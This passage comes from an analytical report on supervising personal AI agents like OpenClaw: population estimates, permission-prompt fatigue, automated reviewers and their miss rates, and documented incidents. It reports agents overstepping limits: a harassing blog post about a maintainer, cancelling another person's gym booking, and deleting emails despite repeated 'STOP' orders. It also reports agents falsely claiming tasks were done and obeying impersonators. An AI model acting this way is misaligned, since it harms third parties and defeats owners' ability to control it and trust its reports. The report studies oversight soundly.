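Still, OpenClaw was the ninth-largest app on OpenRouter that day, more than three months after its downloads had collapsed. An agent whose owner never updates the program adds no downloads but keeps using tokens. Six of the ten most used models were the cheaper "Flash" versions, and a small monthly bill is easy to overlook.

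### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

AI agents can far outnumber the people running them. Moltbook, the social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, soon advertised 1.5 million registered agents. Researchers at the security company Wiz got into the site's database and found about 17,000 human accounts behind them, or 88 agents per account.

One person with a short script can register thousands of accounts, and a registration can exist without a program behind it, so the average of 88 agents per member doesn't show how many the typical member had. The 17,000 accounts are close in number to the 21,639 exposed instances that Censys found in the same week. That may be a coincidence, but both figures suggest a population in the tens of thousands, while headlines at the time reported millions.

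For supervision, the number of agents per owner matters more than the total number of agents or owners. If somebody really did run 88 agents on the default heartbeat, the agents would wake up 4,224 times a day, producing more activity than anyone could read.

### An estimate

No single count gives the number of persistent personal agents, but a rough estimate can start from the scans. It multiplies four quantities:

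- The number of exposed OpenClaw instances. The middle value is Censys's 54,000 from July. The high value allows for agents that the scan failed to recognise, and the low one for decoys, duplicates and owners who have quit since.
- The number of running instances for each exposed one. Nobody has measured this. The download arithmetic gave about 465,000 installations in March, when the strict search found 63,070 exposed instances, or about seven to one. Ten is a rounded guess, with a wide margin on both sides.
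- The share that act on their own. Some owners never add anything to the empty to-do file or schedule a task. Half is a guess.
- A multiplier for similar programs that people run themselves. By late April the four most popular community alternatives had about 124,500 stars between them, a third of OpenClaw's total, according to Li and colleagues. Hermes Agent has grown since then, and in August it was gaining about 9,000 stars a week to OpenClaw's 800, according to Huxiu.

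The middle values give 54,000 × 10 × 0.5 × 1.5, or about 400,000 persistent agents.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High | Total if only this one changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed OpenClaw instances | 40,000 | 54,000 | 120,000 | 300,000 to 900,000 |
| Running instances for each exposed one | 3 | 10 | 30 | 120,000 to 1.2 million |
| Share that act on their own | 25% | 50% | 75% | 200,000 to 610,000 |
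| Multiplier for other programs | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 320,000 to 650,000 |

Setting all four guesses low gives 36,000, and setting them all high gives about 6.5 million, but they are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If each low-to-high range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the errors are independent, the combined 90% range is about 115,000 to 2 million. About two-thirds of the uncertainty (measured as variance on a logarithmic scale) comes from the second row, the number of hidden agents for every visible one. Better scans would do little to reduce that uncertainty.

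The estimate leaves out hosted agents. Meta's Muse gained more than 500,000 users in its first week in September, with over 250,000 active on a given day, according to ClawBeat's *Meta's AI agent Muse draws 500,000 users in a week* (2026), a machine-written digest of a story in The Decoder. Including Muse's daily users would raise the middle figure by about 60 percent. But Muse's users sent two million prompts that week, about four each, which looks more like trying out a chatbot than letting an agent manage an inbox, and Meta can switch the service off. Self-hosted agents are the better population to count when asking which agents could slip out of everyone's control.

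### Four degrees of supervision

How many of these agents are loosely held depends on what their owners do. A simple scale has four steps:

1. The owner approves each action before the agent takes it, and so can prevent a mistake.
2. The owner lets the agent act and reads the logs, the program's record of what it did. They find a mistake at the next reading, perhaps the same evening, and may still be able to undo it.
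3. The owner reads only the agent's own summaries. They find a mistake if the agent recognises it as one and mentions it.
4. The owner reads nothing, and hears about a mistake from a bank, a friend or an angry stranger.

How closely an owner watches an agent is different from the scales of autonomy that researchers use to classify agents. Li and colleagues cite a scale with five levels, from a tool that needs an instruction for every action to a system with no human oversight, and put OpenClaw as high as the fourth. These levels describe what a program can do without a person, so two owners can run the same fourth-level program while one reads every log and the other goes on holiday without checking it.

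An owner can also be at different steps for different tasks. They might approve every payment, skim summaries of the morning's email and never look at what the agent does on its heartbeat. An owner who keeps OpenClaw's default for heartbeat alerts is at the fourth step for those runs, even if they read everything in the chat window. Owners who read only summaries or nothing at all supervise their agents loosely.

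The counts above don't record whether a person read anything, so they don't show what share of owners is at each step. The closest published numbers are Anthropic's statistics on how often programmers approve what its coding tool, Claude Code, asks to do, but a programmer is usually at the keyboard while the tool works. The owners in the well-known incidents can be placed on the scale. The person behind the matplotlib agent, for instance, seems to have relied on its summaries. But those cases became known because something went wrong, so they probably underrepresent careful owners.

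Complaints are another possible source of evidence. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) classifies 521 security weaknesses in OpenClaw that people described in 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues. Problems with access, exposure and injected instructions make up 70 percent. The remaining 154 are split between monitoring and four other categories. This doesn't show that owners are content with what they can see, because an owner who never looks for a log will not complain that it is missing.

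Out-of-date software is a better clue, because updating requires some attention. OpenClaw has a new release every two days or so, so even an owner who updated every Sunday would usually be behind. SiliconANGLE's report in February that only a minority of exposed OpenClaw systems ran the latest release therefore proves little. The figures for n8n are better evidence. Half of the exposed n8n servers whose version Censys could read were at least 103 releases behind, or about four months, according to Hinton. These servers hold passwords for other services, as personal agents do, though many belong to companies. Hinton also reports that before October 2024 about 2 percent of servers running a file-transfer product called Cleo upgraded in a typical month, and that the rate rose to 38 percent after the disclosure of a critical flaw. Many inattentive owners, then, do respond to news of a serious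 flaw.

In an interview on GitHub's blog, OpenClaw's maintainers said that tightening the restrictions on what an agent could access drew complaints from users. People who install an agent to save themselves work are unlikely to welcome the extra work of approving its actions and reading its logs. The complaints may come from the heaviest users, though, who may watch their agents more closely than most owners do.

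All this makes it plausible, but doesn't establish, that most owners are at the third or fourth step for most of what their agents do. If the share is between 30 and 90 percent, the estimate above implies between about 35,000 and 1.8 million loosely held agents. The earlier illustration assumed 300,000, which is inside that range, and ten deliberate releases a month. For neglect to cause ten escapes a month as well, one loosely held agent in 3,500 would have to escape monthly at the low end of the range, or one in 180,000 at the high end.

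### Data that would settle it

The number of hidden agents for each exposed one is the largest unknown and among the easiest to measure. Researchers could ask 300 owners for permission to check whether their agents appear in a scan. If 30 did, the ratio would lie between about 7 and 15, and the highest estimate of the whole population would be about six times the lowest, down from seventeen times. A fair sample would be hard to find, because people who answer a request on an OpenClaw forum probably pay more attention to their agents than people who have forgotten they own one.

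Model providers could use their own records to count the accounts that sent OpenClaw's standard heartbeat prompt on, say, at least twenty of the past thirty days, and how many of those received no message from a person in that time. They could publish both totals without revealing anything about individuals. The counts would miss agents that run a model on their owner's machine. Agents that come through OpenRouter may look like a single customer to the model provider, so OpenRouter would have to do its own count. The foundation could also report how many of its 4.5 million weekly claws are still running a month later.

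Neither figure would show whether owners check what their agents do, because an owner can chat with an agent every day and never open a log. With the owners' consent, researchers could test this by having agents do something odd but harmless at an unannounced time, such as creating a file with a strange name or adding a fake dentist appointment to the calendar. They would then record how long each owner took to notice and how many never did.

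## Permission prompts and why owners stop reading them

Nobody seems to have published such a test on owners of personal agents. The nearest evidence comes from programmers using Claude Code, and it covers the few seconds after the agent has stopped, shown a command and asked whether to run it. Someone who approves a dangerous command while looking at it probably won't catch it in a log later.

### Prompts, allow-rules and bypass modes

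A permission prompt pauses the agent until its owner answers. Besides yes and no, most programs offer some version of "always allow", which saves an allow-rule that lets matching commands run without asking again. A bypass mode removes the prompts. In Claude Code's bypass mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, rules that forbid a command still block it, but allow-rules have no effect because everything else is already allowed.

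The program enforces these rules whatever the model decides, but it does not enforce instructions typed into the chat. Summer Yue, the owner who had to run to the computer to stop an agent deleting email, had told it to "confirm before acting", according to Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). The agent had read the instruction, but nothing in the software made it comply.

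How much an allow-rule permits depends on its wording. When an OpenClaw owner picks "Always allow here", the program saves permission for that exact command in that folder. Claude Code users can write a rule that allows any command starting with "python". That rule effectively permits everything, though it looks modest, because a Python program can delete or upload files.

Many prompts also give owners too little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, finds that most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, give the example of an agent that asks to build a project containing a malicious component. The prompt shows an ordinary build command, so even an owner who reads it carefully can't tell that running it lets the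 component read their login key and change the command line's settings.

### How approval becomes a habit

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93 percent and used the term "approval fatigue" for the way people stop paying close attention to what they approve after enough prompts.

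The 97 percent approval rate is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks, because most commands are harmless and a careful person would approve them too. When Anthropic ran its automated reviewer over 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, the reviewer blocked only 0.4 percent of them, so refusing 3 percent of prompts isn't obviously lax.

Anthropic's better comparison is between permission prompts and plans. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code asks them to approve. Rejecting a plan often means preferring a different approach, so the two rates don't measure quite the same thing, but they do show that the same people can read and push back. A plan arrives once, in English, while users are still deciding what they want, whereas prompts interrupt their work dozens or hundreds of times a day.

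The settings that people choose are harder to explain away. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own allow-rule for shell commands. Anthropic adds that 5 percent allow any shell command outright and another 43 percent have rules like the Python one, though its wording leaves open whether those are shares of all users or only of the people with rules. The share with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some 62 percent of users had at some time used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for the shell, and 25 percent of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. (Some of those sessions presumably ran in a sandbox, where bypassing prompts is reasonable.)

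Why people do this is less clear. Anthropic's launch post for the reviewer, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, gives the practical reason that nobody can start a large job and walk away if the agent keeps stopping to ask. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as growing trust, because people may approve out of habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver. This is a problem for any tool that turns repeated approvals into standing permission.

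*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". It builds on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed that the more an automated system does, the less prepared its human operator is to step in when it fails. An owner whose agent has worked well for a month has had no practice at spotting trouble and may no longer remember how the agent was set up. Mitchell and colleagues draw much of their evidence from other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot, so the size of the effect on agent owners is unknown.

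They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to have authorised. It is unclear whether people adapt over years, but over a single working session they get worse at reviewing permission prompts.

### The planted command

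Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work with Claude Code. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated reviewer.

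| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the commands and the reviewer caught 89 percent. Most of the commands the testers caught were ones the reviewer also caught. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands the reviewer missed, compared with about 16 if they had caught them at their overall rate. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, so adding the human would have gained about half a percentage point.

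Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts. An OpenClaw agent that prompted its owner once per heartbeat would reach fifty prompts in 25 hours.

The study has limits. Anthropic sells the product and designed the test. The testers worked in a practice environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, which probably made them careless, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. They were also professionals, whereas a hobbyist might read more carefully because the files are their own, or might not recognise a dangerous command.

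Yan's study covers people closer to that hobbyist. In it, 113 Americans from outside the software industry went through a simulated day with an assistant that proposed 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what they had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading their private messages. People who approved every action one by one blocked 59.6 percent of those seven, over four times the testers' rate. Eighteen prompts are too few to tire anyone, and each one described the action in plain English, with the amount or the recipient. An unrequested lounge pass is also much easier to recognise than a destructive shell command.

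A second group in Yan's study had a model screen the actions first. The model passed all seven excessive actions to the person, and people approved 46 percent of them. A third group wrote standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put the decision off until the prompt appeared. This group blocked the least. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through, a person had approved 133. Perhaps people assumed their own rules had already filtered out anything serious. All three groups felt about equally in control.

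The simulation touched no real accounts. Yan also added participants to the rule-writing group after the random assignment, so the comparison between groups is less reliable than the basic observation that many people said yes when asked plainly about something they hadn't requested.

### Owners of OpenClaw agents

No published count shows how many OpenClaw owners have permission prompts switched on. OpenClaw runs commands without asking unless the owner changes the setting, which suggests that few have them on. In Claude Code, users have to choose to bypass prompts, and the command-line flag for doing so is called "dangerously-skip-permissions", yet a quarter of sessions started in that mode. The share of OpenClaw owners who see no prompts is probably well above a quarter.

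In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 73,093 Reddit posts by people describing their own use of OpenClaw between January and April. They classified fewer than 3% of the posts as mainly about approval steps. One owner wanted the agent on their Mac mini to stop asking permission for things they had already told it to do, and thought the requests meant it was set up wrong. Another ran the agent on a machine with no screen, where "the approval dialogs never actually appear", and kept a browser window open elsewhere to approve each step by hand. Others were giving the agent more access, including one who was arranging a phone number and a debit card for it.

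Some owners had found arrangements they could accept. One let the agent do all the work on a batch of outgoing email, as long as nothing went out without a human. Ma and colleagues distinguish this kind of gate, which is set once and stays in force while the owner is away, from a request that the owner must answer while the agent is working. They found that owners objected mainly to the requests, particularly repeated ones and ones that appeared where nobody could answer.

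Permission prompts are nearly useless when an agent works at night while its owner is asleep. OpenClaw now refuses a command if nobody answers the prompt, so the owner wakes up to an unfinished job. The quickest way to prevent this from happening again is to turn the prompts off.

### Automated review

Anthropic's answer is auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions and blocks the risky ones. The agent can read files and edit files inside the project without review. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the reviewer. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve something risky. A quick check errs toward blocking, and a slower one reconsiders whatever the quick one flagged. After a block, the agent looks for a safer approach. After three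 blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program asks the human to step in, or shuts the agent down if it is running where no human can answer.

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on those plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later release made it the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan.

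The reviewer's success depends heavily on the kind of danger:

- On 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, an early version missed 17 percent, or about nine. It usually recognised the danger and wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes systems.
- On attacks devised by Apollo Research, a safety company, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened the reviewer.
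- On deliberately ambiguous tasks, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found in April that it missed 81 percent of the actions that went too far. Over a third of all the actions they tested were file edits inside the project, which nobody reviews. They present this as a harder workload than Anthropic's, and the test predates the strengthening.
- On commands with hidden side effects, *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asked the agent to run a deployment tool. Auto mode allowed it, and the tool also overwrote the project's source code.

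Anthropic also compared sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic advises manual review for the riskiest work, so the manual sessions may have involved riskier work to begin with.

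Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 720 prompt injection attacks, and none succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. But the same models resisted nearly as well in bypass mode, where 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded, so the resistance comes mostly from the models themselves. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on Anthropic's post, Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompting. He still asks for independent confirmation, and doubts that any reviewer could catch a malicious package that looks like an ordinary step in running a project's tests. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

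### Whether a reviewer counts as supervision

An automated reviewer doesn't count as supervision by the definition used here, because supervision requires a person to notice. That distinction may not matter much, since the point of noticing is to stop harm. A reviewer that stops 89 percent of dangerous commands, even while the owner sleeps, prevents more harm than a person who stops 5 percent. It also covers some steps an agent would need to take to stay out of its owner's control. Anthropic's standard list of things to block includes installing login keys or scheduled jobs that keep access open, searching for passwords the agent wasn't given, and changing its own permissions. If escapes are rare accidents among very many agents, as the neglect view holds, checking those steps automatically could cut the number of escapes several times over.

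The first objection to relying on a reviewer is that the owner knows nothing about what the agent is doing. The reviewer also judges actions one at a time, while much of what goes wrong with a neglected agent builds up through steps that are each acceptable. An agent told to keep a blog has permission to publish, so a spiteful article about a stranger might pass. A persistent agent also gives the reviewer little to compare an action with, since on most heartbeats the only "request" is a timer's fixed message. OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* says that OpenClaw's reviewer receives the command, the folder and some technical details. From those it can tell whether a command is risky, but hardly whether the owner wanted it.

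The owner also can't count on the agent to say when it has misused files. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files. Among the reports that showed how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68 percent, gave a false account in 11 percent, and admitted what it had done in the remaining fifth. Public reports overrepresent bad cases, but an owner who reads only the agent's summaries depends on the agent to admit misuse.

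A reviewer thus makes a loosely held agent less dangerous, but the agent stays loosely held. It may even become more so, since an owner who never sees a prompt has one less reason to check on the agent. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors to see whether the overseer catches them, enforcing breaks, and rotating shifts. A company could do all of this, but a person with one Mac mini has nobody to rotate shifts with.

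Many personal agents run without a reviewer. Auto mode is part of Anthropic's apps, so an agent that calls an Anthropic model from other software doesn't get it. Even when OpenClaw runs Claude Code, OpenClaw's own settings decide which commands run, and one of those settings allows everything. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* recommends its automatic reviewer for coding agents, but owners have to turn it on. When OpenClaw introduced the reviewer, it wrote, "We are not changing the default today."

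## What unsupervised personal agents have done against their owners' wishes

The best-documented case of a personal agent working without permission prompts or a reviewer is the attack on Scott Shambaugh in February 2026. He published four long posts about it, and the agent's owner eventually described the setup and handed over the personality file. Three other owners have reported trouble in less detail, and researchers tested several OpenClaw agents in a laboratory to see what would go wrong.

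### MJ Rathbun

The agent was called MJ Rathbun. Its owner, who came forward anonymously, told Shambaugh that it was a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. In a message that Shambaugh published on The Shamblog, the owner described having very little contact with the agent. The owner had it set up its own scheduled jobs for almost everything, including finding projects, proposing code changes and answering comments on them. The agent also kept a public blog about its work, so the owner could read that instead of receiving messages.

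One of the projects was matplotlib, which programmers download about 130 million times a month. Its volunteers require a human who understands the code to take responsibility for every contribution. The agent chose a task labelled "Good first issue", a small speed-up that Shambaugh had found, measured and written up. He had spent longer on the write-up than he would have needed to make the change, because he wanted to give a beginner something to practise on. The agent submitted the change, which by its own measurement cut one operation from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. On Tuesday 10 February, Shambaugh closed the request, writing that the agent's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent and that the task was for human contributors.

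The agent then researched Shambaugh, searched the wider internet for personal information about him, and stated invented details as fact. Longterm Wiki's *Gatekeeping in Open Source* preserves part of the article it wrote, which lists seven speed-ups by Shambaugh that matplotlib had accepted and argues from them that he was a hypocrite. The article, about 1,100 words long, also accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting a "little fiefdom". The agent published it on its blog and posted the link under the closed request, with the advice "Judge the code, not the coder". In a second article, the agent drew lessons from the episode, one of which was to fight back.

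Shambaugh later pieced together a timeline from the agent's GitHub activity and published it on The Shamblog. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours in. It also posted an apology during that time but left the attack online. On 12 February, Willison (2026) noted that it was still working on other projects and blogging as it went. He thought the attack was significantly worse than the unwanted "acts of kindness" that agents from a project called AI Village had sent well-known programmers the previous December.

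The agent did check in with its owner. When it reported a comment or a mention, the owner usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me" or "respond how you want". The owner denies having read the article before it was published. When the agent passed on the angry reactions, the owner told it to act more professionally. According to a comment the agent left on GitHub, the owner later also told it to work things out with maintainers and stop using tokens on arguments.

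The agent described a situation to its owner and waited for instructions, which was in effect a permission prompt. The owner responded with standing approval, much as a programmer does by adding an allow-rule for the shell, except that this approval covered what the agent wrote about strangers in public.

The owner kept the agent running for six days after the attack and hasn't explained why. During that time, the agent continued to offer code to other projects. After the owner came forward, Shambaugh asked them to shut it down. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the owner deleted the virtual machine and the rented server, and that, according to its profile, the agent would "cease all activity indefinitely".

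Shambaugh estimated on The Shamblog that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked to its article instead of his account. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story, but had to retract its piece because it included quotations from him that an AI tool had made up. After further discussion, the maintainers decided that the speed-up was too fragile and depended too much on the machine, so they wouldn't have accepted it from anyone.

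As security specialists recommend, the owner ran the agent in a sealed virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the owner's private data out of the agent's reach. This did not protect Shambaugh, because the agent did the harm through a blog and a GitHub account that it was supposed to use. The owner also switched between models from several companies, and Shambaugh points out that no one company could see everything the agent was doing.

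All of this relies partly on the word of an anonymous owner. Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the attack without being told to. The comparison with other cases below assumes the owner's account is true.

### The personality file

OpenClaw's default SOUL.md includes lines about having opinions and being resourceful before asking, and it invites the agent to rewrite the file as it learns who it is. Rathbun's version went further. It opened by calling the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions, call things out, swear when it fits and champion free speech. Under the heading "Don't stand down", it told the agent to push back and not let humans or other AIs intimidate it. One section, "The Only Real Rule", read: "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game."

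Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. Getting a language model to behave badly usually takes a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's safety training, often with layers of role play or strange strings of text. This file describes a character in plain English, with no such tricks, and the model played that character.

He also thinks the behaviour is easy to trace to the file, and he is right. The agent had instructions to hold strong opinions and resist intimidation, and it received a refusal that mentioned it was an AI agent but not what was wrong with its code. The file also contained the short rule "Don't be an asshole", which clearly covers an article calling a volunteer insecure, but half a dozen other lines encouraged the opposite.

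It isn't clear who wrote those lines. Some look human-written, such as the misspelled "Your a scientific programming God!" Others read like AI text, and the owner doesn't know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" got into the file. The agent also spent time on Moltbook early on and may have picked things up there. Shambaugh's best guess is that the owner wrote several lines and the agent edited and added others. He asked for the file's history, which would settle the matter, but the owner shared only the final text.

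Who wrote the combative lines matters for the neglect view. If the owner wrote them, anyone who read the file on the first day could have seen the trouble coming. If the agent wrote them, a reasonable file got worse while nobody was reading it, and the same could happen with any unwatched agent that has permission to edit its own file. Rathbun's file did instruct the agent to tell its user about any change, but an owner whose standing reply is "dont ask me" might not take much notice.

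### A gym class, an inbox and 500 messages

In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported on a man it called Andrew, who had asked his OpenClaw agent to book his morning gym classes. The agent got around the gym's limit on how far ahead members could book and reserved classes months in advance. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him up.

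The agent found that the booking software didn't check whether the person cancelling a reservation was the person who had made it. It tested this by cancelling the reservation of the member at the head of the list, then told Andrew that he was now third. When he asked it to undo the cancellation, it answered, "Bad news – I can't add them back". Andrew later had the agent write to the software company about the flaw.

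Andrew had asked whether something was possible, and the agent did it. It called the cancellation a test, but a careful tester would have found out how to restore a booking before cancelling someone else's.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber security agency, published a notice about the case the next day. ASD (2026) used the case as an example of specification gaming, in which an AI system achieves the stated objective in a way that conflicts with what the person wanted. It advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to review and approve the agents' actions, particularly where other people may be affected. Niusha Shafiabady, an IT professor who spoke to Information Age, put more of the blame on the gym's software, because the flaw existed before the agent found it.

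Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, called the case "pretty fun" and said the latest models from the top laboratories would usually refuse to do such things. The AI Incident Database's *Andrew Bird* entry lists the model as Claude Opus 4.6, which was a recent model from one of those laboratories. The whole story is open to doubt because Andrew works for a company that sells AI products, many readers suspected that he had embellished it, and he has since deleted the blog post where he first described it.

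Summer Yue's story has better evidence, because she posted screenshots. Yue directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory and had used OpenClaw on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. She then told it to look through her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had already removed every line about being proactive that she could find in the agent's files.

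The real inbox was too big to fit within the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. When a long session reaches that limit, OpenClaw replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. By Yue's account, the summary left out the instruction to wait, so the agent kept working on the inbox without it and deleted hundreds of emails.

In Willison's transcript of the screenshots, Yue asked the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01 and to stop at 6:02, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on, with notes in its commands such as "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Possibly her messages were queued until the agent finished its current job, in which case the model had not yet received them. From her phone, Yue could control the agent only by chat message, and she had to kill the processes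 on the Mac mini to end the deletion.

Afterwards the agent apologised and wrote itself a permanent rule to show its plan and get explicit approval before acting. This is an improvement because a rule in a memory file survives compaction, which a chat message may not, but the rule doesn't force the agent to comply.

Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, installed OpenClaw at the end of January and had it send him a news summary every morning. When he gave it access to iMessage, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed other contacts. The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents*, a reprinted Bloomberg story, doesn't explain what caused this. Boyd concluded that the software "wasn't buggy. It was dangerous", and changed its code himself. Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, replied that it was unfinished and meant for technically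 skilled people who understood the risks, a description that fits Boyd.

### Six agents and twenty testers

News stories contain only what the owner or the victim recorded. *Agents of Chaos*, the February 2026 experiment that found ten substantial vulnerabilities, has a fuller record because researchers kept the agents' conversations and could inspect their machines. Natalie Shapira of Northeastern University and colleagues ran six agents on OpenClaw and gave them email accounts, persistent memory, a shell and access to a shared Discord server. Some used Anthropic's Claude Opus and others used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, some making ordinary requests and others trying to break them. Each agent had an owner, but most of the people who wrote to it were not its owner.

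The failures included these:

- A researcher who was not the owner asked an agent to keep a made-up password secret, and then to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting a single message, so it wiped its whole local mail setup and reported that the secret was gone. The email was still on the mail company's server.
- An agent refused a stranger's direct request for a Social Security number. Asked to forward the whole email instead, it sent the message with the number still in it.
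- A researcher changed their Discord display name to match an owner's. In the channel where they had been talking, the agent noticed that the account was a different one. In a new private channel it accepted the name and followed orders to delete its own files.
- A researcher set two agents to relaying each other's messages, and the exchange went on for at least nine days.

In several cases an agent also reported that it had finished a task when the state of the machine showed otherwise.

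The agents resisted other attempts. They refused instructions that a researcher had hidden in encoded text. They also refused to forge the sender of an email, or to change stored records directly instead of through the normal interface. Two of them discussed an email from somebody posing as their owner and agreed to ignore it. The email warned that an attacker controlled the owner's Discord account, and the agents checked this poorly, by asking that same account.

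Most of the failures were mistakes about whom to obey or what had happened. Like Andrew's agent, the agent that wiped its mail setup had a reasonable objective but no proper tool for it, and took a drastic step that was available. None of the failures above involved an agent trying to get away from its owner.

The experiment can't show how often such things happen in ordinary use. Twenty people who were looking for weaknesses found many in two weeks, but a typical owner's agent spends most of its time reading newsletters and calendar entries. Researchers don't read that agent's logs, though, so its failures may go unnoticed.

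### Sorting the cases

Four questions distinguish these cases better than the word "rogue" does: whether the agent was pursuing its owner's goal, whether the owner had forbidden its method or just hadn't foreseen it, when the owner noticed, and whether the agent stopped when told.

| Case | Was the goal the owner's? | Forbidden or unforeseen? | When did the owner notice? | Did the agent stop when told? |
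|---|---|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun | Partly: the owner wanted code accepted, not a critic shamed | Unforeseen, though one vague line in the file ruled it out | After publication, when the agent reported the reaction | The owner told it only to be more professional, then let it run for six days |
| Gym class | Yes | Unforeseen | At once, from the agent's own message | It had already finished, and couldn't reverse the change |
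| Yue's inbox | Yes | Forbidden | While it was happening | No, until Yue killed the processes |
| Boyd's messages | Unclear | Unforeseen, as far as the reports go | Presumably soon, on his own phone | Unknown; he changed the code |
| Wiped mail setup (*Agents of Chaos*) | No, a stranger's | Unforeseen | Afterwards | It had already finished |

The goals these agents pursued are fairly reassuring. In the three news cases where the reason is known, the agent was trying to do what its owner had asked for or something close to it. Rathbun's article comes closest to showing an agent with a goal of its own, but it was an attempt to get a code change accepted. In the laboratory, the agent took on a goal that wasn't its owner's because another person talked it into doing so.

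The second column shows that only Yue had explicitly forbidden what happened. Few owners would think to tell a booking assistant not to cancel other people's reservations, or a programming assistant not to publish character studies of volunteers. Adding more prohibitions would help prevent repeats of past problems but do little to prevent new ones. This is a reason to use controls that don't depend on foresight, such as a rule that nothing goes to a stranger until the owner has read it. One owner in the study of Reddit posts had set up such a rule for outgoing email.

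Noticing earlier would have made a clear difference only in Rathbun's case. Eight hours passed between the start of that stretch of work and the attack, and the owner could have stopped the article at any point before it went up or taken it down afterward. Andrew knew within moments but could do nothing, because the agent couldn't reverse the change. Yue was watching and still lost hundreds of emails.

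### Whether any of these agents was rogue

A rogue agent, as defined earlier, keeps acting even though no person or company directs it or can readily stop it. None of these agents met both conditions.

Rathbun came close to the first. For days at a time nobody sent it more than a sentence, and it chose its own projects, replies and articles. But its owner could delete the server and eventually did. The agent looked rogue to Shambaugh because he couldn't stop it and didn't know who could. GitHub could have ended the code requests by suspending the account, but that wouldn't have shut down the agent.

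Yue's agent met the second condition for a few minutes, when it carried on against explicit orders and Yue had no working control within reach. It stopped as soon as Yue got to the machine, so access to the machine was the control that mattered. An owner who has lost the login to a rented server and has only the chat window is in the same position as Yue at 6:03, but will need longer to reach a control that works.

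Neither Boyd's agent nor Andrew's was rogue by this definition, although the headline about Boyd used the word. Boyd's agent obviously malfunctioned, while Andrew's was too effective at doing what he seemed to want and promptly reported what it had done. Whether Andrew is legally responsible for the stranger losing their place doesn't depend on whether his agent was rogue.

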